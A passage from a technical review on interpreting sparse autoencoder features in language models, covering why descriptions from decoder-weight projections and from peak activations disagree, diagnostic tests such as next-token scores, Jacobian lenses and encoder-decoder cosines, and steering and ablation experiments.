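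### Descriptions that wake dead features

A projection-based description can also suggest inputs that activate a feature when nobody has observed any. One experiment used such descriptions to activate many supposedly dead features in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 64628 in layer 23 had no recorded activations, but its projected tokens were all about games and players. It fired on a line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives, and amplifying it made the model write about games.

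In this experiment, sentences that Gemini wrote from the descriptions activated only 12% of the features that the researchers managed to activate, far fewer than single tokens did. The comparison is uneven because they tried about 1,450 token sequences per feature but only 150 sentences. Still, a written description can leave out the exact token required to activate a feature.

### Training a model to write the descriptions

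In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction, which they insert into the model's internal state at a placeholder in the prompt. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each feature, and another model writes four texts to fit each candidate. The candidate whose text activates the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a weaker one becomes the rejected answer. The researchers train the model on these pairs in two rounds.

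The researchers used the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues on 300 unseen features per layer. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, their descriptions scored 68.0% on the input test, compared with 49.0% for Neuronpedia's default labels, and 76.0% on the output test, compared with 69.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the output gain runs from 0.7 to 12.7 points. The input score probably improved more because training rewards only activation. When the researchers increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, the output score fell, which they attribute to selecting narrower descriptions.

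The two scores also diverged with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, the input score stayed above 80% in layers 29 and 37, while the output score fell to its lowest value in layer 37. Token overlap is also close to zero in this part of the network, so both approaches suggest that what activates a late feature is a poor guide to what it promotes. However, the descriptions aren't based only on the weights. They start from the decoder direction, but training selects the ones that match the activations, so their success on the input test doesn't show that the weights and activations agree independently.

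He and colleagues also measured how often unrelated features get similar descriptions. They took 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, selected the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least alike, and counted how many of these had descriptions among the 10% most similar. If the descriptions had nothing to do with the directions, the expected rate would be 10%. The rate was 3.74% for the trained model, 6.66% for Claude's labels and 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which is worse than chance.

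Vague labels are a likely cause. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained model described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for seeding and migrating databases. Labels this vague could easily count as a match in a comparison between weights and activations, even though they belong to different features.

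### Two labels from the same activations

Two descriptions of a feature can also disagree when both are based on its activations. A 2026 forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, labelled 40 features of Gemma-3-27B in two ways. The first method had Claude write a label from the five texts on which the feature fired most strongly. The second ran the same texts through the model, translated the resulting activation vectors into words with a natural language autoencoder from Anthropic, and had Claude write a label from those translations.

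For one feature, the first method's label described the word "Redbubble", the name of a print-on-demand website, and function words in text about the site. The second method's label was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". Neither label fits all the texts. The top three mention Redbubble, but the seventh is a note about a software bug fix and the eighth is an article about an Indian forest bandit.

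Both sets of labels scored close to chance when another Claude model used them to pick out activating texts. In a separate test with sentence embeddings, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that did not activate the feature than to texts that did. The author later judged the design inadequate, because the labels came from the five texts that activated each feature most strongly and the tests used the next ten. The study covered 40 features from one layer, so the results provide little evidence about autoencoders in general. Neither labeling method used the decoder weights, so a disagreement between weights and activations can't explain why the labels diverged.

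An analyst comparing weight-based and activation-based descriptions needs to know how much two activation-based descriptions of the same feature differ. To measure this, the analyst can split the activating texts into two random halves, describe each half separately and compare the descriptions. If the two descriptions match for 60% of features, a 55% match between weight-based and activation-based descriptions is close to the most that the method can detect.

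### Themes that aren't there

A language model can find a theme in almost any list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues prompted a model to find "a cohesive theme or concept" in projected tokens and to disregard noise, but gave it no option to say that the tokens had nothing in common. Liu and Deng avoided this in their test of token lists by letting the judge answer only yes or no, and by including random unrelated words among the examples that should get a no. A model that writes descriptions should also be able to answer that the tokens have nothing in common, and testing it on random tokens would show how often it does so.

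Comparing the two descriptions also needs a control. Judges usually give a graded score, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), where a language model rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The model agreed with human judgments 81.25% of the time, but that doesn't show how it would treat descriptions that differ only in scope. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which also puts decoder directions into words, describes one feature as "forever", while Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The labels are related, but the feature's strongest activation is always on "forever", and only SAEVerbalizer's label identifies that word.

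The mismatched-pair baseline for token lists also works for descriptions, where it would show how generous the judge is. The analyst gives the judge mismatched pairs of descriptions mixed in with the real ones. Suppose the judge finds a relation in a share $p_{\text{real}}$ of the real pairs and $p_{\text{mis}}$ of the mismatched ones. If it accepts unrelated real pairs as often as mismatched ones, the share of features whose descriptions are truly related is

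$$r = \frac{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{mis}}}{1 - p_{\text{mis}}}$$

In the hand comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, readers found some relation in 87% of the pairs. If the same readers had found a relation in 10% of mismatched pairs, $r$ would be 0.86, and if they had found one in 60%, $r$ would be 0.68. The 41% figure for pairs with similar descriptions would probably change less, because readers are less likely to mistake two unrelated descriptions for the same concept than to imagine a link between them.

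### Descriptions that fit everything

Mismatched pairs also expose vague descriptions, since a description like "technical terms" will match many features in a layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) divides most failures into descriptions that are too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs, and descriptions that are too specific, such as "black cat" for one that fires on all cats. The input test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues can pass both kinds. For example, if Gemini writes five sentences about animals and one mentions a dog, the dog neuron's average activation will be higher on those sentences than on five unrelated ones.

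Liu and colleagues use a stricter version. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the description, and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first group that activates the feature and the share of the second group that doesn't. For "animals", most prompts in the first group would fail because they are about cats or horses. If the first share is 0.2 and the second is 1, the score is only 0.33. For "black cat", the near misses would include white cats, which activate the feature and lower the second share.

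Their output score similarly adds points when a description covers tokens whose logits rise when the feature is amplified, and subtracts points when it covers tokens whose logits fall. On 100 Gemma features, descriptions from the amplification method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored 27.8%, compared with 66.7% for the agent that Liu and colleagues built. The agent had an advantage because it could revise its descriptions using feedback from the same score.

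Controls can also come from other features. EleutherAI scored random descriptions alongside the real ones, and suggested testing each description on texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical trial results, has a language model write passages for each feature's concept name, then checks whether the feature activates more on passages for its own name than on those for other names. It also repeats the naming procedure with random directions instead of autoencoder features. To compare weights with activations, an analyst could name each feature from its projected tokens and run the same test. A vague name would do poorly because passages written for other features would activate the feature about as often.

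## Finding the cause of a low score

A low input score can mean that a feature detects one concept and promotes another, or that the method produced a wrong interpretation of the weights or the activations. There are seven likely causes, and more than one can apply to the same feature. The analyst can test most of them with little extra work, using the data already collected for the score.

### The feature detects one thing and promotes another

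A feature may fire on the words that come before a concept and promote the concept itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features like this when they traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They labelled one group of features "say a capital" because it pushes the model toward the names of capital cities. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to approximate the model's feed-forward blocks (described in *Circuit Tracing*). A residual-stream autoencoder can learn features that work the same way.

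A "say a capital" feature has to be active on the token before the capital, so its peak tokens would be words like "is" and "of", while its projected tokens would be names like "Austin" and "Sacramento". The input score would be 0 even though both readings are correct. This can happen even if the encoder and decoder directions are the same, because by a late layer the residual stream at "is" already contains a prediction of the next word, and a feature can detect and reconstruct that prediction along a single direction.

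If a feature's input score is low because the feature predicts the next token, both lists are coherent and the projected tokens could plausibly follow the peak tokens. The next-token score tests this by comparing the projected tokens with the tokens after each peak, which takes no new model runs. Suppose 12 of a feature's 40 peaks come just before one of its projected tokens, and other features' peaks almost never do. The feature then has a next-token score of 0.3, and its input score of 0 does not suggest a faulty reading.

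The promoted word can also come much later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic added a direction for "lightning" to a Claude model's activations while it processed a user's message. The model used the word only when it reported whether it had detected an implanted thought. To catch delayed effects, the analyst can look for projected tokens among the ten tokens after each peak. The mismatched-pair baseline needs the same window, because a longer window produces more accidental matches.

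The feature's label may hint at the cause. Neuronpedia has a labelling method that uses the top logits and, according to the site, is better at identifying features that make the model more likely to output a particular token next.

### Later layers use the feature

Some features may have no clear projected tokens because their main effect is on attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, then copies information mainly from the positions that match best. Liu and Deng calculate the query and key that each feature's decoder direction would produce in the next layer, and score every pair of features:

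$$q_i = \text{LN}(d_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_j = \text{LN}(d_j)\,W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query vector. For each query feature $i$, a softmax over all features $j$ turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that, in at least one head, receives on average more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries. The table gives the share of features that meet each definition, averaged over layers.

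| Role | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialist | 39.54% | 53.82% | 9.75% |
| Key hub | 2.90% | 6.15% | 0.85% |

These shares depend on the cutoffs. If ten keys need to receive only 25% of a feature's attention, the share of query specialists rises to 69% in Gemma-2-2B, 80% in Gemma-2-9B and 29% in Llama. Llama's shares may be lower partly because its autoencoders have 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma's, so each feature competes with more features. A larger autoencoder may also split one role among several features, each with a weaker score.

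The simulated attention differs from real attention in two ways. In the simulation, every feature competes with the whole dictionary, but only a small fraction of features are active at once in real text. The simulation also normalises each decoder direction by itself, which makes it as large as a whole residual stream. In a real forward pass, a feature that made up a fifth of the normalised stream at both positions would contribute only 1/25 of the simulated score, so the model's attention could be much less concentrated.

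Liu and Deng therefore checked the roles by ablation. They set a query specialist's activation to zero at the token where it fires most strongly and measured how much the next layer's attention changed. They compared each specialist with a feature that had no attention role, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The median change, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.010 and 0.246 for specialists and below 0.002 for the comparison features. The specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs in every layer they tested. In 88% to 98% of pairs, removing a key hub also changed attention from later positions to its position more than removing a comparison feature did.

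An attention role alone doesn't explain a low score, because more than half the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists. In the Gemma models, features with coherent token lists tend to take part less in attention, but the two groups overlap substantially. An attention role combined with an incoherent projected list is a better sign that attention explains the low score. This combination is most likely in the middle layers, where coherent lists are rarest, input and output scores are both low, and Gemma features are most involved in attention.

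The weight-based test takes one matrix multiplication per head and needs no text, but it only covers the next layer, and a feature may instead matter to a much later one. *Query Lens* proposes that each later layer responds to only a small part of a feature's direction, which the paper calls a channel. To test this, the researchers sampled 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and fitted a simple linear map from the features to each later layer's response. Maps that ended at the same layer overlapped strongly, even when they started from different layers. However, the paper's overlap measure compares the spaces that contain the layers' responses, so the result is weaker evidence about which part of a feature each layer uses.

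### The projection doesn't work at that layer

The vocabulary projection covers only a feature's direct path to the output and leaves out what later blocks add in response. For a small change in activation $a_i$, *Query Lens* writes the full effect on the logits $y$ as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = W_U^{\top} \left[\prod_{k > l} (I + J^k_{\text{feedforward}})(I + J^k_{\text{attention}})\right] d_i$$

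where $l$ is the feature's layer and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in a block's input changes its output. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has 34 blocks after it, so multiplying out the brackets gives $2^{34}$ terms, about 17 billion. Each term is one path from the feature to the output. The vocabulary projection keeps only the term $I$, the path on which no block responds.

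Leaving out the later layers can completely change which tokens have the highest projections. For feature 4209 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the top tokens include "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram" without the later layers, and "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF" with them.

*Query Lens* also reports how much the missing terms affect the input score. The researchers compared four lists of 25 tokens per feature. Two start from the decoder direction, with and without the effects of later layers, and two start from the encoder direction, with and without the effects of earlier layers. The table gives the average input scores in percent.

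| Token list | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, direct path only | 11.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Decoder, with later layers | 26.4 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Encoder, direct path only | 7.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Encoder, with earlier layers | 39.3 | 21.8 | 14.1 | 21.7 |

Including the later layers raised the decoder's score in all four models, so the projection caused some of the low scores. Even then, most peak tokens were missing from the list. On the output side, the researchers counted how many of the 25 tokens that amplification promoted most were in the list. This share rose less, from 12.6% to 15.2% in GPT-2 and from 7.8% to 9.3% in Gemma-3-1B.

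The other way to include later layers is the tuned lens, which fits an affine map (a matrix and a bias vector) from each layer to the last one, so that the layer's activations predict the model's final output. It did no better than the plain projection on most of the comparisons in *Query Lens*. *Query Lens* attributes this to the tuned lens learning from whole residual-stream vectors, which combine many active features, and so not transferring well to one feature's direction. Gurnee and colleagues add that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer and miss the intermediate steps, because its training target is the output distribution.

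Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the average of the model's own Jacobians:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. The average is over 1,000 prompts and all positions $t' \ge t$. To apply the lens to a feature, the analyst replaces $d_i$ with $J_l d_i$ before the usual normalisation and unembedding. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, so there is little reason to attribute a low score there to the projection.

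Earlier in the model, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens can give very different results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001. The lenses were applied to a whole activation vector, though, not a single feature.

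Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens's output noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. They also found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features have decoder directions aligned with the space the lens describes. The rest are mostly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features. For many features, an incoherent list from the lens may be correct, because the feature doesn't dispose the model to say anything in particular.

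Averaging also hides some effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_l\, v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the last layer. The factors $\rho_c$ and $\rho_\tau$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across contexts and across later positions, respectively. If a feature raises a word's logit by 2 in half of contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it. A feature for something that changes from word to word, such as word type, is also at a disadvantage compared with a feature for a document's topic. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed the predicted effects only in a simple probabilistic model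 and a toy transformer, so it is still unknown how often they occur for autoencoder features in large models.

The language of the text used to fit the lens also matters. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses for the model Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, although the activations were identical. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. A feature could therefore match its peak tokens under one lens and not under another just because the two lenses list tokens in different languages.

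Sparse Readout Prism addresses that problem by comparing features of the unembedding matrix instead of tokens. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors, so that near-synonyms and translations can share features, and then splits a token's logit into contributions from those features. With two Jacobian lenses for Qwen3.5-9B, one fitted on English text and the other on German, the top tokens differed for up to 87% of prompts. At one layer, though, the same feature contributed most under both lenses for 81% of prompts. The method doesn't change how a lens carries activations to the last layer, so it can't make an unreadable layer readable. It could help match projected tokens to peak tokens by showing that they score highly for the same reason.

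This cause is likely when a feature in an early or middle layer has an incoherent projected list but a coherent one under a lens that includes later layers. The test is easy to run on many open models because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers fitted lenses for the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The analyst should also check whether the same tokens top every feature's list. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post, only nine different tokens ranked first across all the prompts, and all were generic filler.

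### The encoder and decoder directions differ

The projected tokens come from the decoder direction, but the encoder direction determines when the feature fires. The two can differ even when a feature detects and restores exactly the same thing. Suppose the residual stream contains two features, $x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, whose directions have length 1 and a cosine of $c$. If the encoder used $d_1$ to measure the first feature, it would get $a_1 + c\,a_2$, so the feature would seem active whenever the other one was. The direction that gives exactly $a_1$ is

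$$e_1 = \frac{d_1 - c\,d_2}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \cos(e_1, d_1) = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

With $c = 0.6$, the cosine between the encoder and decoder is 0.8. The encoder has shifted away from $d_2$, which avoids false activations, and its token list will also shift away from the other feature's tokens.

Liu and Deng found that the average cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is about 0.8 in the Gemma-2-9B autoencoders, but drops to about 0.55 in the early layers. It is well below the Gemma values throughout Llama Scope. Even 0.55 is high, since two random vectors with 3,584 coordinates would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But at 0.55, only 30% of the encoder's squared length lies along the decoder, so the two token lists can differ considerably.

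For the encoder's own list of tokens, Liu and Deng project the encoder direction onto the embedding matrix:

$$\ell_E(f_i) = W_E\, e_i$$

In the Gemma 2 models, this projection gives nearly the same results as the decoder's, with coherent lists for about a quarter of features and the same dip in the middle layers.

The result is very different for Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings. In its early layers, many features have a coherent encoder list, but almost none have a coherent decoder list. The share of features with a coherent encoder list falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the network, while the share with a coherent decoder list rises to over 50% at the last layer. Early Llama features can therefore be interpreted only through the tokens that activate them, and late ones only through the tokens they promote.

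Liu and Deng take this to mean that early features specialise in recognising tokens and late ones in predicting them. The claim about late features is less certain, because the encoder projection also ignores the layers in between, which have transformed the token's embedding many times by a late layer. For feature 35333 in layer 17 of Gemma-3-1B, the plain encoder projection gives unrelated fragments, but *Query Lens*, which includes the earlier layers, gives words for "bank" in several languages. Some late Llama features may also recognise particular words that the plain projection doesn't show.

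The contrast between Gemma and Llama suggests that much of Gemma's early-layer agreement comes from tied embeddings, which make a feature that only records the current word appear to promote it. This is an inference, because Liu and Deng measured whether each list was coherent, not whether it matched the peak tokens. Results from Cho and colleagues fit this account. They found single-word features in Llama by comparing decoder directions with input embeddings, and 60% of those features were in the first six layers.

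Tied embeddings may not explain all of the contrast between Gemma and Llama, because Google's and Llama Scope's researchers also trained their autoencoders differently. Tied embeddings also don't guarantee agreement, since GPT-2 small has them and its average input score was only 11.7%. One could test the explanation directly by computing the input score for early Llama features twice, once with the decoder projected onto the unembedding matrix and once onto the embedding matrix. If only the embedding matrix gives a high score, the agreement in early Gemma layers is probably weak evidence about what those features make the model write.

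A single feature may score low because its encoder and decoder directions differ, in which case its encoder-decoder cosine will be low compared with the rest of its layer. Recomputing the input score with the encoder's list tests this. If the score rises, the feature does fire on recognisable tokens, and the original score was low because it used the decoder's list.

### The peak token is incidental

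Some features stay active through a whole passage about a topic or situation, and the token where activation peaks may have little to do with the feature. A feature for medical research might be active throughout an abstract and peak on "the" in one text and "were" in another. Its projected tokens could be "patients" and "placebo", giving it an input score of 0.

Features like this are probably most common in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top token of the Jacobian lens stays the same from one position to the next. In the first layers, the rate was rarely above chance. It rose sharply about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle and fell back toward chance in the last few layers.

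If a feature's activation is spread over many tokens, its peak token may be incidental. The analyst can measure the spread by dividing the peak activation by the sum of all activations in the passage. The result is 1 if the feature activates on a single token, and about 0.06 if its activation averages 8 over 20 tokens with a peak of 10. A more direct test is to replace the peak token in each text with another word that fits and run the model again. If most of the activation remains at that position or on the tokens around it, the peak token was incidental.

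In that case, the analyst should build the activation-based list from every position where the feature is active and rank the tokens by enrichment, which is a token's share of those positions divided by its share of the corpus. Words like "patients" then rise to the top and "the" drops out. Comparing this new list with the weights gives a fairer input score.

A limited corpus can also produce incidental peaks. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, point out that even a corpus's top examples may activate a direction only weakly, or may be about something else. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction, rewarding it when the text's activations pointed the same way. Batches of eight generated texts activated 89% of the autoencoder features in the test. For 30% of the features,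 the generated texts produced a stronger activation than any text in the corpus.

If the feature peaks on different tokens in the generated texts than in the corpus texts, and the tokens from the generated texts are among the projected ones, the corpus caused the low score. But the generated texts aren't always a better guide. They were less varied than the corpus passages, and an automatic labelling method described features worse when it worked from the generated texts.

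### The feature suppresses the token that triggers it

A feature can also lower the probability of the word that activates it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports this for feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models. Many neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens. Their output promotes possible next tokens and removes information about the token that triggered them. The removal makes sense because the current word is rarely the next one.

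For a feature that works this way, the peak tokens would be at the bottom of the vocabulary projection, so the input score would be 0 even though the two lists are closely related. Arad et al. and Cho et al. compared the peak tokens only with the top of the projection, so neither study could have detected such features.

Suppression seems more likely in autoencoders trained on feed-forward blocks, and in transcoders, than in autoencoders trained on the residual stream. A feed-forward autoencoder reconstructs the block's output, including anything that cancels a token, while a residual-stream autoencoder reconstructs the running total, where a cancelled token may be absent. This is an inference from how the autoencoders work. It would fit the large gap that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found between projection-based and activation-based descriptions of feed-forward features, but that gap has other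 possible explanations, including features that detect one word and promote a different one.

The test uses scores that the analyst already has. For each peak token $q$, compute the share of the vocabulary that scores lower in the feature's projection:

$$r(q) = \frac{|\{t : \ell_t < \ell_q\}|}{V}$$

Most values of $r$ will be close to 0 if the feature suppresses its triggers, and they will be spread out if the peak tokens are unrelated to the projection. They can also show that the projected list was too short. For example, a peak token with $r = 0.999$ ranks about 256th in Gemma 2's vocabulary, which is outside the top 20 but much higher than expected by chance. As with the input score, the analyst should compare these values with those for other features' peak tokens, because some tokens score high or low for almost every feature.

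### One or both lists are noise

Any direction has twenty highest projected tokens, and any feature that fires has top activations, so either list can be meaningless. The token list is probably meaningless if it fails the coherence tests, stays incoherent under other lenses, and the feature has no clear attention role. To see what noise looks like in a given layer, the analyst can project a few hundred random directions and compare their token lists with the feature's.

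The easiest way to check the activations is to split the texts randomly in half and measure what share of the peak tokens from one half also appear in the other. If 20 peak tokens from one half have almost no overlap with 20 from the other, a low input score isn't evidence against the weights. The overlap can be low because the peaks are noise or because the feature follows context. To tell which, the analyst can write a description from one half of the texts and check it against the other half. The description should still fit if the feature follows context, but not if the peaks are noise.

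Features that fire very often or very strongly need particular care. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's dominance, meaning how much it contributes to the total activation on an input. In a typical autoencoder, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, supply 7.8% of the total activation. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest. A frequent feature has plenty of example texts, so its lack of a clear theme can't be due to a small sample.

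Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features are more redundant, with decoder directions nearly identical to those of other features. This could lower the input score even if neither list is noise. Such features have nearly the same projected tokens, but training rewards using few features at a time, so they may fire on different texts. One might fire mostly on "primary" and match its projected tokens, while the other fires in a few unusual contexts and doesn't match them. Combining the peak tokens of features with nearly identical decoder directions before computing the score would test this.

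### Choosing which test to run first

The noise tests should come first, because most of the other tests are only useful if the lists are more than noise. The next-token score and the rank of each peak token should come next, since they need no new model runs.

| Cause | Sign | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Detects one thing and promotes another | Both lists are coherent, and projected tokens could follow peak tokens | Next-token score |
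| Later layers use the feature | Incoherent projected list, often in a middle layer | Attention scores in the next layer, then ablation |
| Projection doesn't work at that layer | Incoherent projected list in an early or middle layer | Repeat the projection with a Jacobian lens or *Query Lens* |
| Encoder and decoder differ | Low cosine compared with the rest of the layer | Input score with the encoder's token list |
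| Peak token is incidental | Activation spread over many tokens, or common words as peaks | Replace the peak token and run the model again |
| Suppresses its trigger | Peak tokens near the bottom of the projection | Share of the vocabulary that scores below each peak token |
| Noise | Incoherent projected list, or peak tokens that vary from sample to sample | Random directions for the weights, split halves for the activations |

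The "hair" feature (feature 8827 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B) shows how the table narrows the search. Its top projected tokens are all forms of "hair", so the weight-based list is unlikely to be noise, and a pure attention role is also unlikely. Only three layers follow layer 22, and the plain projection is usually reliable that late in a model. The main remaining possibilities are that the feature fires just before "hair", that it stays active through passages about hair and peaks on incidental words, or that its encoder responds to something else. Using the example texts on Neuronpedia, the next-token score would test the first possibility and the spread of activation would test the second.

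## Testing each reading by intervention

Most of the tests so far use token lists and texts that the analyst already has. In an intervention, the analyst changes either the feature's activation inside the model or the model's input text, and records the effect. The two changes test different readings.

### Which experiment tests which reading

Suppose the analyst overrides feature $i$'s activation, replacing $a_i$ with a new value $a_i'$. The residual stream then changes by a multiple of the decoder direction:

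$$x' = x + (a_i' - a_i)\, d_i$$

Ablation sets $a_i'$ to zero, and steering sets it above its natural value. The encoder direction does not appear in the equation and only determines $a_i$, which the analyst has overwritten. Any effect on the output therefore comes from the decoder direction and from how later layers respond to it, so both experiments test the weight-based reading. Liu and Deng point out that, for this reason, ablation can't check the token lists they make from the encoder. To find out what the encoder detects, the analyst has to run the model on new text without changing the feature and record $a_i$.

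Ablation removes a feature's contribution on a text where the feature is active, so it tests the feature at its natural strength. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because other features can carry the same information. Steering can add a feature to any text, but often at strengths that never occur naturally. Steering therefore shows what the decoder direction can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

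The results also depend on how researchers put the edited activation back into the model. Arad and colleagues replace the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so their results mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) compute the error $x - \hat{x}$ before the edit and add it back afterward, which leaves only the feature's effect.

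### The output score

The output score measures how far amplifying a feature promotes its projected tokens. Arad and colleagues give the model the prompt "In my experience,", which suggests no particular topic, and raise the feature's activation to

$$a_i' = a_i + 10\, a_{\max}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. They look up the 20 projected tokens in the model's next-token distribution and keep the one with the best rank. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the rank-weighted probability and the output score are

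$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The rank factor barely affects the output score. A token at rank $r$ has probability at most $1/r$, because the tokens ranked above it are at least as probable. At rank 100 the probability is at most 0.01, while the rank factor in Gemma 2's vocabulary is still 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the probability of the best projected token after amplification, minus the usually negligible probability before it. A score above 0.5 means that a projected token is now the model's most probable next token.

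Only one token counts toward the output score. A feature that raised all 20 projected tokens to a probability of 0.05 each would score about 0.05, even though those tokens would then hold all the probability. A feature that strongly promotes tokens outside its list scores close to 0. A low output score therefore means that the projection did not predict the effect, which could still be large.

Arad and colleagues found that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. Most features lie close to one of the axes in their plot of the two scores. The table gives examples from Gemma-2-2B, with the words that appeared when the researchers steered with each feature.

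| Feature's projected tokens | Layer | Input score | Output score | Related words in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | "school" |
| "engineers" | 11 | 0.756 | 0 | None |
| "exposure" | 16 | 0.8 | 0 | None |
| "have" | 3 | 0.911 | 0.126 | "been" |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses" |
| "profile" | 19 | 0.023 | 0.734 | "profile" |
| "crime" | 19 | 0 | 0.451 | "crime", "murder" |
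| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.808 | "hair" |

Layer depth explains some of this separation. Input scores are high in early layers and output scores are high in late ones, so a plot of all layers together would show few features high on both, even if the scores were unrelated within each layer. Comparing features within a single layer would show whether those that score high on one measure are less likely to score high on the other.

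### What steering does to the example features

Arad and colleagues tried each feature at twelve strengths, from 0.2 to 20 times $a_{\max}$, and let the model continue 50 neutral openings such as "She saw a". With the "primary" feature at a medium strength, the continuation was about a teacher who taught the woman's son. They class this as no steering effect, though a teacher fits the theme of primary school, and one sentence is too little to tell whether the feature had an effect. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as mentioned at the start.

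These results count against the reading that the feature promotes "primary". They indirectly support the activation-based reading, because the feature seems to write the information that the current word is "primary". The high input score was misleading only about the feature's output, probably because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings.

The "hair" feature behaves as its weights predict. At the best steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it wrote almost nothing but "hair". This confirms what the feature promotes but not what it detects, because the model would write the same text whatever normally activates the feature.

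Even the few features with high scores on both measures can have readings that differ. They detect a word and promote its likely continuation, as the "general" feature on Neuronpedia does. Amplifying the "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" over and over, though "lenses" is 18th among the feature's 20 projected tokens, after many forms of "contact". The "have" feature produced "been", tenth on its list, and a feature for "long" produced "term", 16th on its list. Each list includes both the words that the feature fires on, which account for its input score, and the words that follow them, which account for its output score. A shorter list would probably have left out "lenses" and given the "contact" feature an output score near 0.

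Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

They computed it between each feature's top projected token and the tokens the model wrote, using word counts from a corpus of web text. For features with a high output score and a low input score, the average was negative, because the model mostly wrote the top token itself and words rarely follow themselves. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher values, whatever their output score. The corpus had counts for only 100 to 200 token pairs per model, so the evidence is modest, but it fits the individual examples.

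They also tested whether the output score predicts steering across many features. They measured success by the average number of projected tokens in each generated text of up to 20 tokens. Without filtering, this average was 0.5 to 0.6. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes gave no significant gain. Both the output score and this measure depend on the projected tokens ("school" would count as a failure on both), so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

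### The AxBench results

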